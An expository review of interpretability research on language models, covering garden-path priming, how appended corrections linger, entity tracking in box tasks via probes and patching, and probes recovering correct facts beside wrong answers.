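| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Garden path: the object reading forms and then fails |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | The comma prevents the object reading |
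| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No comma, but "slept" cannot take an object |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | A comma, and a verb that cannot take an object |
| While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | The deer really is the object |

The first four versions combine into one contrast:

$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

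The subscripts give the prime's verb, with its comma if it has one. Suppose *L* is 2.0 after "hunted" and 1.2 after "slept" without commas, and 0.9 and 0.8 with them. Changing "slept" to "hunted" then raises *L* by 0.8 without a comma and by 0.1 with one, so *A* is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 nats. The subtraction cancels any general effect of the verb or of a missing comma. The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the conditions for forming the object reading.

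*A* was positive in all 22 models that took part in every priming experiment, and clearly above zero in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats, so the garden path roughly doubled the odds of an object reading in the next sentence. *A* is larger when the garden path is replaced with the last version in the table, where the deer really is the object. The garden-path effect is 76% of that larger value, and Ding calls this effect the residue of the rejected analysis. On 48 more sentences, held out until the method of analysis was final, *A* was again positive in all 22 models, but the median was only 0.36 nats.

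To test the comma explanation more directly, Ding used "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lacks a comma but has no possible object for "hunted", since "they" can only be a subject. The garden path still raised *L* by 0.47 nats more than this sentence, so a habit of leaving out commas can't explain most of the effect.

The words "hunted the deer" might also have an effect regardless of their grammatical role. They appear in "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the deer cannot be the object. This passive version produced only 12% of the garden-path effect in the median model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than 50% in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In those models, a good part of the residue may come from reading "the deer" as the object of "hunted" because the words are adjacent, without regard to the rest of the sentence.

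Rejected readings also affect the text that models write. Ding had 12 models continue fragments like "While the nurse washed" and classified the continuations. In the same comparison, the share of continuations with an object was 5 percentage points higher on average, and it rose in 11 of the 12 models.

### An adaptation in the opposite direction

The simpler comparison that van Gompel and colleagues used with people gives a different result in models. In seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models, a garden path led to significantly fewer continuations with an object than the same sentence with a comma. The drop was 17.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B. This happened because these models often turned the fragment into another garden-path sentence, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried", in up to 29% of continuations. When these are excluded, garden paths led to more continuations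 with an object in all 12 models.

So models also pick up the structure that the garden-path sentence turned out to have. Two theories of priming in people predict different effects from garden-path sentences. If a structure primes because it stays active after use, the sentence should favour the object reading, especially when the reader was more committed to it. If priming is a form of learning from prediction errors, the sentence should favour the correct structure, because the error occurs when the object reading fails.

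Ding found signs of both using a second measure that doesn't involve commas, the surprisal at "cried" after "While the nurse washed the baby". High surprisal means the model had expected the baby to be the object. The residue on this measure averaged only 0.05 nats and was significantly positive in five models and significantly negative in four. Two opposing influences largely offset each other in this average. In all 22 models, the residue was larger when the model had more strongly expected an object after the verb in the prime. In 21 of them, the residue on this measure was smaller when the word that ruled out the object reading had been more surprising to the model.

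That second relationship could have arisen because the sentences differed in other ways. In a further experiment, Ding kept each prime the same up to "the deer" and varied only what followed. More surprising continuations reduced the residue in the three models where the earlier analysis had found an effect of surprise, and had almost no effect in the other two. This is evidence that some models, though not all, adapt to the correct structure.

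### Which states carry the influence

If later text picks up the object reading from the states of "the deer", replacing those states should remove the residue. To test this, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the garden-path sentence with those from the version with a comma, where the model already treats the deer as a subject, and let the model recompute the rest of the sentence. The target could then attend to the new states at "the deer", at "ran into the woods", or at both, and to the original states everywhere else.

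Replacing the states at "the deer" left 37% of the residue on average across nine models. In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only 1% remained, with upper confidence limits of 21% and 22%. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left the average residue almost unchanged, at 1.01 times its original size. In the two largest models it almost doubled, probably because the original states of the main clause also carried the adaptation, which had been reducing the residue. The surprisal results are consistent with this explanation. On that measure, replacing the states of the main clause raised the residue in all nine models, and replacing those of the noun phrase lowered it.

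Patching can also reduce an effect just by disturbing the model. To test for this, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with states from the same garden-path sentence preceded by "It was a quiet morning". The new states came from a different context but still reflected the object reading. At least 70% of the residue remained in each of the seven models tested. The influence therefore depends on the information about the deer that the model had computed by that point in the sentence.

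How the states encode this is less certain. A probe trained on sentences without commas distinguished subjects from objects with 96% to 99% accuracy in sentences with commas. Shifting the states along the direction that separates objects from subjects removed more of the residue than random shifts did, but only in three of seven models. Ding concludes that the model spreads the information over more than one direction. Another possibility is that the distinction the probe detects is only part of what influences later text.

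### Statements that a later sentence corrects

Besides garden-path sentences, which overturn a grammatical reading implicitly, Ding tested explicit corrections, using 200 short texts built from ten templates. One example was "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text continued "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured the log-probability of "Thursday" minus that of "Monday". A control text began with "The dinner is on Thursday" instead, so "Thursday" appeared equally often but never as the day of the meeting.

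Compared with the control, the old value gained 0.6 to 2.3 nats in eight of nine models. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lost 2.2 nats, as if the correction had counted against Thursday more than never linking it to the meeting would have.

A corrected statement can make the wrong answer more probable without changing the model's answer. Suppose that after the control text, Monday is 100 times as likely as Thursday. A pull of 2.3 nats towards Thursday multiplies its odds by ten, which leaves Monday ten times as likely. A model that always picks the most probable word would still answer correctly. If Monday had been only twice as likely, a pull of 1 nat would be enough to change the answer. Ding's discussion describes the eight models as still preferring the original value after it is corrected, but the experiment shows only that they favour that value more than they would have without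 the original statement.

To find out how the old value reaches the answer, Ding blocked attention between chosen positions. In six of the nine models, the pull survived when Ding blocked only the answer's attention to "The meeting is on Thursday", but disappeared when the block covered all later positions. The old value must have reached the answer through the words after the statement, including the correction itself. In the other three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, blocking only the answer's attention to the statement at least halved the pull, which suggests that the answer draws on the old sentence directly.

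The evidence for this direct route is mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking the answer alone reduced the pull to 0.16 times its original size, but blocking all later positions left it at 1.13 times that size. A simple direct route would not produce that pattern. Also contrary to Ding's expectations, replacing the states of the old statement with states computed after the word "Mistake:" left most of the pull in place. So a corrected statement and a rejected reading of a sentence can both persist, but often by different mechanisms.

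### Priming and wrong answers are different measures

To test whether the residue and the wrong answers in the previous section have the same cause, Ding took the sentences from the 2001 study of human readers and asked models "Did the man hunt the deer?" As expected, they said yes much more often after the garden path than after the version with a comma. But sentences that produced more of these wrong answers did not leave a larger residue. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, the correlation between wrong answers and residue across sentences ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because each measure gave consistent results when calculated from separate halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.77 to 0.98.

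Whether a model answers correctly is therefore not evidence of whether the rejected reading still influences what it writes next. This fits with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma's answers made little use of the features behind its next-word predictions. The two effects could still share a cause, though. Whether a model says yes depends heavily on how plausible it is that the man was hunting the deer, and such differences between sentences could hide a shared cause. The priming measure concerns a nurse and a baby, so it shows that a grammatical structure persists, not that the model still takes the deer to have been hunted.

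### Failed predictions and limits

Ding recorded predictions before each confirmatory experiment, and several failed. On the sentences set aside for testing, a stronger expectation of an object predicted a larger residue on the surprisal measure in only 6 of 15 models, and the predicted effect of surprise appeared in 9. Neither relationship held in NP/S sentences like "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", though 19 of 22 models did show a small residue there, averaging 0.03 nats. Adding a sentence of context to strengthen or weaken the object reading failed a preliminary check in all 11 models, so the causal evidence for the residue comes from interventions in six to nine models.

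Ding also chose the main contrast after looking at results from the first two models. The later replications make it unlikely that this choice produced the residue, but they don't show how large the residue would be in ordinary text. All the sentences were in English, the corrections followed fixed templates, and the study included no closed models.

### Appending a correction or removing the text

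Ding concludes that adding a correction to a model's context is a weaker intervention than removing the text it corrects, because the old version remains available to later predictions. The priming experiments can't show how often this leads to errors, but other studies have measured errors directly.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art", and asked for the latest value in each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, and most errors were earlier values from the same category. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped little. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. Accuracy fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Models differed widely. Claude 4.5 Opus recalled the latest values almost as well as the first, whereas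 OpenAI's o1 was the best at recalling first values and among the worst at recalling the latest.

Length alone does not explain these errors. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, kept prompts equally long and varied how often a value changed. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect without changes, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable. They use a simplified model of attention to explain why old values accumulate influence. If the chance of copying a value equals the attention it receives, the odds of choosing the current value over any of *k* old ones are

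$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *s_c* and *s_j* are the attention scores of the current and old values, and *T* controls how sharply attention favours high scores. Each old value adds a term to the denominator. If all the scores are equal, three old values make an outdated answer three times as likely as the current one, even though the current value is still in plain view. The formula also shows why a correction can work perfectly well in a short text: one old value does little harm if the current one scores much higher.

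Repeating an old value, even to say that it no longer applies, can make a model more likely to give it as the answer. When Guo and colleagues moved such a reminder closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either case. More recent models failed on harder material, logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between slots. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, but both got all 40 right when they were given only the final state. Following these logs requires many dependent steps, so old values may not be the main cause of the errors.

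Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, made a more direct comparison, in Llama-3.1-8B, between appending a correction and replacing the outdated text. Each text contained one outdated fact, and the questions required combining two facts. The test included only questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one, so replacing the text would fix every answer. Appending a one-sentence correction fixed about a third of the answers. When 511 updates about other facts were included alongside the correction, it fixed 9%.

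The wording of a correction mattered more than how the model received it. When the correction named the question it answered, the model used it in 93% of cases. But the model also adopted false corrections worded this way 88% of the time, so the wording is not a safe remedy. Shepard concludes that the model was complying with the wording rather than recognizing a relevant update.

An appended retraction can also have too much effect. In a task from Park, Lim and Choi (2026), *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The user first states that candidate B has priority, then withdraws the statement. Ten open models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept it only 46.7% of the time when B did. Brief written reasoning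 raised the second figure to 74.5%. The models often discarded the conclusion along with the withdrawn statement, even though B's score was enough to justify it.

Removing outdated text avoids these problems only if everything derived from it is removed too. In the six models where later words passed on the old value, deleting only the original sentence's stored states would probably not be enough, and the model would have to reprocess the text that followed. The same applies to conclusions that an assistant has written down. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected facts in an assistant's memory but left the conclusions it had drawn from them. Accuracy on later questions was 90.7%, and it rose to 99.6% when they also removed the outdated conclusions.

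## Objects in boxes: working out the state only when asked

A correction states what it replaces, but most changes in a text are less explicit. If Mara takes a key out of a drawer that held nothing else, the drawer is now empty, although no sentence says so. A model could track such changes by updating a representation of the whole situation after every event, or it could store the events separately and combine them when a question arrives. Both methods can produce correct answers, so researchers have looked inside models for evidence of which one they use.

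### Early evidence for a running picture

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reported signs of the first method in BART and T5. Both models have an encoder, which reads the text without a causal mask, and a decoder, which writes the output. Some of the texts listed the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. A linear probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the encoder's states for the words that described its initial contents. With T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers but got all seven right in only 14.3% of cases. With BART, the figures were 75.0% and 7.6%.

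They also tested whether the models use this information. They took two texts that were identical except that the first ended by draining the first beaker and the second ended by draining the second. They then copied the model's internal states for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 then wrote were consistent with both being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered texts. BART showed a similar effect.

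Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the probing results and found that most cases were easy. The contents of 62.7% of the beakers were the same at the end as at the start. Another 24.9% had become empty, which a single instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" can reveal. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in only 3.1% of the others. The copying experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it involved only drained beakers. It shows that the models used the effect of one instruction, not that they kept track of a sequence.

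BART and T5 also differ from today's assistants in that their encoders have no causal mask, so the states for "the first beaker" can reflect an instruction three sentences later. In a model that reads from left to right, those states are fixed before the first instruction, so any updated representation of the beaker must be at later positions.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a test without these shortcuts. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects, and then up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". No operation empties a box outright, and general knowledge doesn't help the model guess which box contains a given object.

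GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's initial contents. GPT-3.5 did better, listing the exact contents more than a quarter of the time even after seven changes to the same box. Kim and Schuster attributed the difference to training on computer code, which constantly changes the values of variables. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) later found that training on code also helped open models.

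Some of the difficulty comes from the artificial format. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where one object ended up. People were right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on how they had to answer. When the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation, a model with 410 million parameters matched human accuracy. Two models of about 70 billion parameters were almost perfect. Replacing the objects with invented words like "pothlard" changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models were not relying on where such objects usually go. But these tests measure only outputs, and Drożdż and Heilbron note that such tests can't identify the method the models use to produce them.

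### Looking for the contents of every box

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated the method in Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They reworded the box task to put each object before its box ("The peach is in Box 1"), so that a model can't complete "Box 1 contains the" by finding the same words earlier in the text. The table shows the contents of three boxes after each step of a shortened example.

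| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and both the jar and the clock are in Box 2. | lamp | peach | jar, clock |
| PUT: Put the watch into Box 1. | lamp | peach, watch | jar, clock |
| REMOVE: Remove the jar from Box 2. | lamp | peach, watch | clock |
| MOVE: Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, lamp | clock |

The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the". At that last "the", Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes, with one probe in each set for each of the 100 possible objects:

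- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none. The correct output is Box 2 for the clock and none for the jar.
- Local probes predict only whether the object is in the box that the question asks about. The correct output is yes for the watch and no for the clock.
- Mention probes predict whether the object has appeared in the text at all.

The global probes should succeed if a model keeps track of all the boxes' contents as it reads, but only the local probes should succeed if it gathers the contents of one box when the question names it. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes' accuracy for objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the state at "the" contained information about other objects, but not about which boxes they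 were in. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks because most objects in a text are not in the box in question, so a probe that always predicted "no" would often be right. An appendix gives more informative numbers. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were in it.

The model might instead store each box's contents where the text last mentions that box. In the example, the number at the end of "Move the lamp in Box 0 to Box 1" comes after everything relevant to Box 1, so the model's states at that number could contain the full list of peach, watch and lamp. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at these positions. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. The contents were much easier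 to read after the question than after the last operation that changed them.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model combines the operations in parallel, rather than working through them one by one across the layers at the last position. If it worked through them in order, what Box 1 contained before the last operation should be easiest to read in earlier layers, and its final contents in later ones. Instead, probes could read both in about the same layers, though they read the earlier contents less accurately. Being able to read the earlier contents doesn't show that the model computed them, because one operation leaves most of a box's contents unchanged.

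Transformers can learn a more systematic method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned procedures resembling an associative scan, which combines neighbouring steps into blocks and then combines the blocks. Tang and colleagues suspect that models don't do this in the box task because every operation names the objects it affects. A model can therefore do much of the task by finding the right names.

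### How the model retrieves an object

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) had already traced how Llama-7B finds an object in a box when nothing moves. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that alters only what one component passes to another. A circuit of 72 attention heads matched the full model's 66% accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

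The heads form four groups, and Tang and colleagues found the same arrangement in CodeLlama-13B. To retrieve "peach" in the example, they work as follows:

1. At the box number in "the peach is in Box 1", heads collect information from that phrase, including where the peach comes in the order of objects.
2. At the box number in the question, heads attend to the earlier mention of Box 1 and copy the peach's position in that order.
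3. At the final "the", heads attend to the box number in the question and copy the position again.
4. In later layers, other heads at "the" use the position to find the word "peach", and make it more probable as the next word.

Until the last step, the heads pass along an object's position in the text rather than its identity. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories about two characters who fill containers with drinks. In one story, beer was mentioned first and coffee, the correct answer, second. In another, the correct answer was tea, which was mentioned first. The researchers copied the state at the last position from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", so by then the state contained the word itself. When they did it between layers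 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the story it was processing. The copied state must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in that story.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest that models work this way because the story comes before the question, and working out every possible answer in advance would be wasteful. A model can instead mark pieces of information so that it can retrieve them once the question is asked. Step 1 above does this as the model reads. The answer therefore depends on representations formed during reading, but these link objects to boxes one phrase at a time.

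The model processes objects added by a PUT operation in much the same way. The heads that handle them in the early steps are mostly different from those that handle the initial description, but they do a similar job. Both sets encode position in the same way, and the directions found for one work equally well for the other.

CodeLlama-13B often fails to combine a box's original objects with those added later. After a single PUT operation, the first object it named was correct 91% of the time, but its full list was correct only about 19% of the time. It usually gave either the original objects or the added ones, and rarely both. A model that had already stored a finished list for Box 1 would be unlikely to make this mistake.

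These results make the box task an example of the second kind of disconnect described at the start, in which the model doesn't build the relevant representation until the question arrives. If someone asks about Box 1 and then about Box 2, the model works out each answer separately. Nothing guarantees that the answers agree, so a model could place the lamp in both boxes or in neither.

### Removing an object from every box at once

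A removal is harder to trace than an addition because a model that handles it correctly leaves a word out of its answer. Tang and colleagues first compared each object's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, with and without a removal in the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, including a removal raised the scores of most objects in the text. The removed object's score rose least, so it fell relative to the others. This also happened, to a lesser extent, when the question was about a different box from the one in the removal.

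Tang and colleagues then trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as absent, present or removed. In a phrase like "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes worked well at both "jar" and the box number. To find out which position the model relies on, they erased the information from one at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again. Erasing it at the box number did not, so the model relied on the information at "jar", even though the probes worked slightly better at the number.

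The model therefore seems to attach a "remove" tag to the object without tying the tag to a particular box. This causes no errors in the original box task, because no two objects share a name, so an object removed from one box is not in any other.

Suppose instead that Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. After an instruction to remove the pill from Box 0, the model is asked what is in Box 3. The retrieval heads can find both "jar" and "pill" in the description of Box 3. But the tag on "pill" lowers that word's score whichever box the question is about, so the model may answer only "the jar", even though the pill in Box 3 was never removed.

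Tang and colleagues tested this prediction and two others, using 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object and, in those cases, how often erasing the tag brought it back.

| Text before the question | Wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly left out: Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired: CodeLlama-13B | Repaired: Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
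| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The case of the two pills is the best test. The instruction about the hat makes no sense as written, and a sensible reader might conclude that the writer meant the hat in Box 3, so some of those omissions could result from a reasonable guess.

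The models differ in the third case, where the text puts the peach back. A permanent tag on "peach" should still keep it out of the answer, and CodeLlama-13B often left it out. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake, so in that model a later operation can override the tag. The 50% repair rate for Llama-3.1-70B in this case is based on only a handful of errors.

The repair supports the explanation but isn't a practical fix, because the percentages are for whichever single layer worked best, and erasing the tag also restores objects that really are gone to the models' answers. The explanation is also incomplete. A removal affects its own box more strongly than the others, which suggests that the models have some box-specific mechanism too. When Tang and colleagues looked for one that works by position, as retrieval does, patching the whole removal phrase produced the expected answer only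 about 15% of the time.

### What the probes could have missed

The case against a running picture depends on probes failing to find one, and a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in another form. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, shows how much the choice of decoder matters. The stories in this study describe people carrying objects between rooms. From Qwen2.5-7B's states at the end of each sentence, a linear probe correctly identified an object's location 42.0% of the time. Liu then trained a more elaborate decoder to predict where each person is and who holds each object, and combined these predictions with a fixed rule:

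$$\hat{O}_{o,t} = \begin{cases} \text{the predicted location of the holder of } o & \text{if someone holds } o\\ \hat{O}_{o,t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{O}_{o,t}$ is the predicted location of object *o* after sentence *t*. If Mary picks up a ball and walks to the kitchen, the ball is in the kitchen too, and it stays there if she drops it and leaves. This decoder was right 98.1% of the time.

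Liu also ran the decoder on the vectors that represent the words of each sentence before the model's first layer processes them. These vectors can't contain a representation of the situation, yet accuracy was 98.5%, because the decoder was keeping track of the events itself. The model may therefore never have represented the situation, and the decoder's accuracy doesn't show that the linear probe missed anything.

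Another of Liu's results fits better with the findings of Tang and colleagues. A small nonlinear network that read each sentence's final state separately identified people's locations only 50.9% of the time. Allowing for nonlinear encoding was therefore not enough to recover all the locations from that position in a middle layer.

Tang and colleagues looked for each box's accumulated contents at the operations, but only in the model's last layer, where states mainly serve to predict the next word. Earlier layers might contain more information about the contents. A separate test of whether removals and additions accumulate from one operation to the next also found almost nothing, but it too used linear probes. Each probe in these tests reads one position at a time, so all of the tests could miss a representation spread over many positions.

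The models also performed poorly when the prompt contained no worked examples, as in the probing experiments. CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box at most 28.5% of the time, whatever the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B was right 26% to 56% of the time without examples and 57% to 91% with two. A model that has understood the task might keep better track of the boxes while reading. Tang and colleagues did find that examples changed how removals affected the scores.

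The interventions are stronger evidence than the probes. They show that CodeLlama-13B's answers depend on tags attached to individual objects, and this explanation predicted errors that nobody had tested for. A model with an accurate, updated list for each box should not lose the second pill. But this evidence only shows how the model produces its answers, and the model could also keep a running record of each box's contents, which those answers don't use.

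### Asking first, or showing the text twice

Tang and colleagues always put the question last. If the question about Box 1 came first, the causal mask would allow the model to track that box as it read, and the model's internal states at each operation could then depend on which box the question was about. The experiments don't show whether models would do this.

When a question comes with answer options, putting it first also puts the options before the passage, and models did badly with that order in Ok and Lee's tests. Repeating the whole prompt avoids this trade-off because the model reads the passage again after the question, and the options again after the passage.

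The results from Leviathan and colleagues fit this explanation. In multiple-choice tests without a passage, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when the question came first. Repetition also produced strong gains in all seven models on the task of finding which name in a list comes between two others. A third copy often improved results further on this task and on the task of finding the 25th name.

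Repeating only the question doesn't have the same effect. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that it neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. A second copy of the question at the end of a prompt doesn't change the model's internal states for the passage.

Repeating the prompt helps models much less when they reason in writing. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in 22. They did not test modes designed for long reasoning, but they observe that models trained to reason through reinforcement learning often learn to restate parts of the request themselves.

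Unlike repetition, written reasoning also lets a model in the box task list what is in Box 1 after each operation, and later tokens can attend to the latest list. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because it breaks the task into shorter stretches. In CodeLlama-13B, the information at the box numbers became harder to read as the number of operations grew, and a list the model has just written has to last through fewer operations.

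## Correct information in the hidden states beside a wrong answer

In the box task, probes found little trace of each box's updated contents before the question arrived. In other experiments, probes have recovered the right answer from a model's hidden states even when the model gave a wrong one. Researchers often describe this as the model knowing more than it says. If they are right, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model misread the text, and its hidden states could be used to catch false answers. But researchers train probes on correct answers, so a probe may have learned some of this knowledge in training instead of finding it in the model.

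### Recovering who lives where

The clearest evidence about information in the prompt comes from Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They gave Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions, short texts that each stated the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. They then tried to recover these facts, in a form like LivesIn(Carol, Italy), from the model's hidden states for the text itself.

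Their method has two parts. First, linear probes read names, countries, occupations and foods from the state at each token. This is fairly easy, because the words are right there. The second part works out which country belongs to which person. It relies on an earlier finding that these states are approximately sums of two vectors:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

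Here $E_k$ is the name of person *k* and $A_k$ is something true of that person, such as their country. The *f* vectors represent the words, and the *b* vectors mark which name and country go together.

To find the directions that carry this marking, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two people's *b* vectors, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which changes to the states of a name and a country would make the correct answer probable again. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough to capture the marking. When they swapped that part of the state between two names, the model swapped the countries in its answers. So the model uses this information when it answers normally.

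The probes were trained on template sentences and tested on short stories and Spanish translations as well. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. The overlap is again the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one set, so a set with four of the six correct facts and two wrong ones scores 4/8, or 0.5.

| Text | All six facts right: asking / probes | Overlap: asking / probes |
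|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% / 97% | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% / 55% | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 40% / 26% | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% / 98% | 0.49 / 0.99 |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 4% / 55% | 0.48 / 0.90 |
| Spanish translations after the same instruction | 6% / 24% | 0.51 / 0.76 |
| Spanish translations, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0% / 9% | 0.00 / 0.68 |

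On ordinary texts, asking the model works at least as well as probing its hidden states. The probes do better only when something pushes the model towards wrong answers. The instruction to answer the opposite came before the text, so it could have affected the hidden states of every later word, but the probes' results hardly changed.

These tests don't show that the model failed to use what it had read, though. A model that gives the opposite of the right answer may have retrieved the right answer and used it to produce the opposite. The same may be true of the model trained to answer Spanish questions wrongly. In both cases the wrong answer could depend on an accurate representation of the text, which would not be a disconnect in the sense used here.

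A third test, of gender bias, is more relevant because the model was not asked for wrong answers. One text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then says that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The model has to give the CEO's gender. Both its answers and the probes were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probes were significantly less biased than the answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that the stereotype interferes twice, first when the model links people to genders and again when it answers. Only the later interference creates a gap between the model's reading and its answer, since the earlier one is a misreading.

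The method covers only one model and fixed lists of 14 to 60 possible values, and with three people in a text, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. The method also doesn't show what attitude the model takes to the propositions it represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes a proposition from attitudes such as believing, wanting or merely supposing it. A probe that recovers LivesIn(Carol, Italy) shows that the model has linked Carol to Italy, but the model might make the same link for a statement it treats as false.

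### Finding the right passage and still answering wrongly

Models often answer incorrectly when the information they need is in the middle of a long prompt. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models fail to find this information or find it but don't use it. In one task, they gave a model 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. In another, they gave it 30 documents and a question that only one document answered. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the position of the right pair or document from the model's hidden state at the prompt's last token.

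The best layer's probe found the correct identifier's position almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong identifier or replied that the information wasn't there. The probes were also more accurate than the answers for documents, wherever in the prompt the right document was. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell". Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and Gemma showed the same pattern.

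The probe, however, recovers only a location. To answer, the model must also copy the identifier from that location or understand the document there, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail at this step. The box experiments suggest how this might happen. In those experiments, models first worked out an object's position in the text and only later retrieved the word itself, so a model could have the right position and still retrieve the wrong thing.

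In prompts with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often when a probe best located the right document at a later layer, which fits this explanation. Perhaps a model that locates a passage late has too few layers left to use it. This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether changing the encoded position would change the answer. The last token also comes after the question, so the probes don't show that the model had picked out the passage while reading.

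### Causal direction and a bias towards yes

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a large gap between hidden states and answers on yes/no questions about cause and effect. The 80 main test items contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered only 35% to 53% of them correctly. A linear probe recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model, although it was trained only on items that agreed with common sense. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the same position from which the model produces its answer.

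Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on ordinary yes/no questions, but 98.8% when it had to choose between options A and B, which showed the two possible directions of cause and effect. This is good evidence that the model can wrongly answer "no" even when it is able to work out the direction, and obtaining it requires no access to hidden states.

The probing result is less secure. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in their main test the correct answer is partly confounded with the form of the question, so a probe could score well by recognizing the form. They rely instead on a controlled set of items that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes/no answers were both right on all of these items, so the items that best exclude the confound show no gap. When the researchers left two of the six types of item out of the probe's training,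 its accuracy on one of those two types fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every item correctly.

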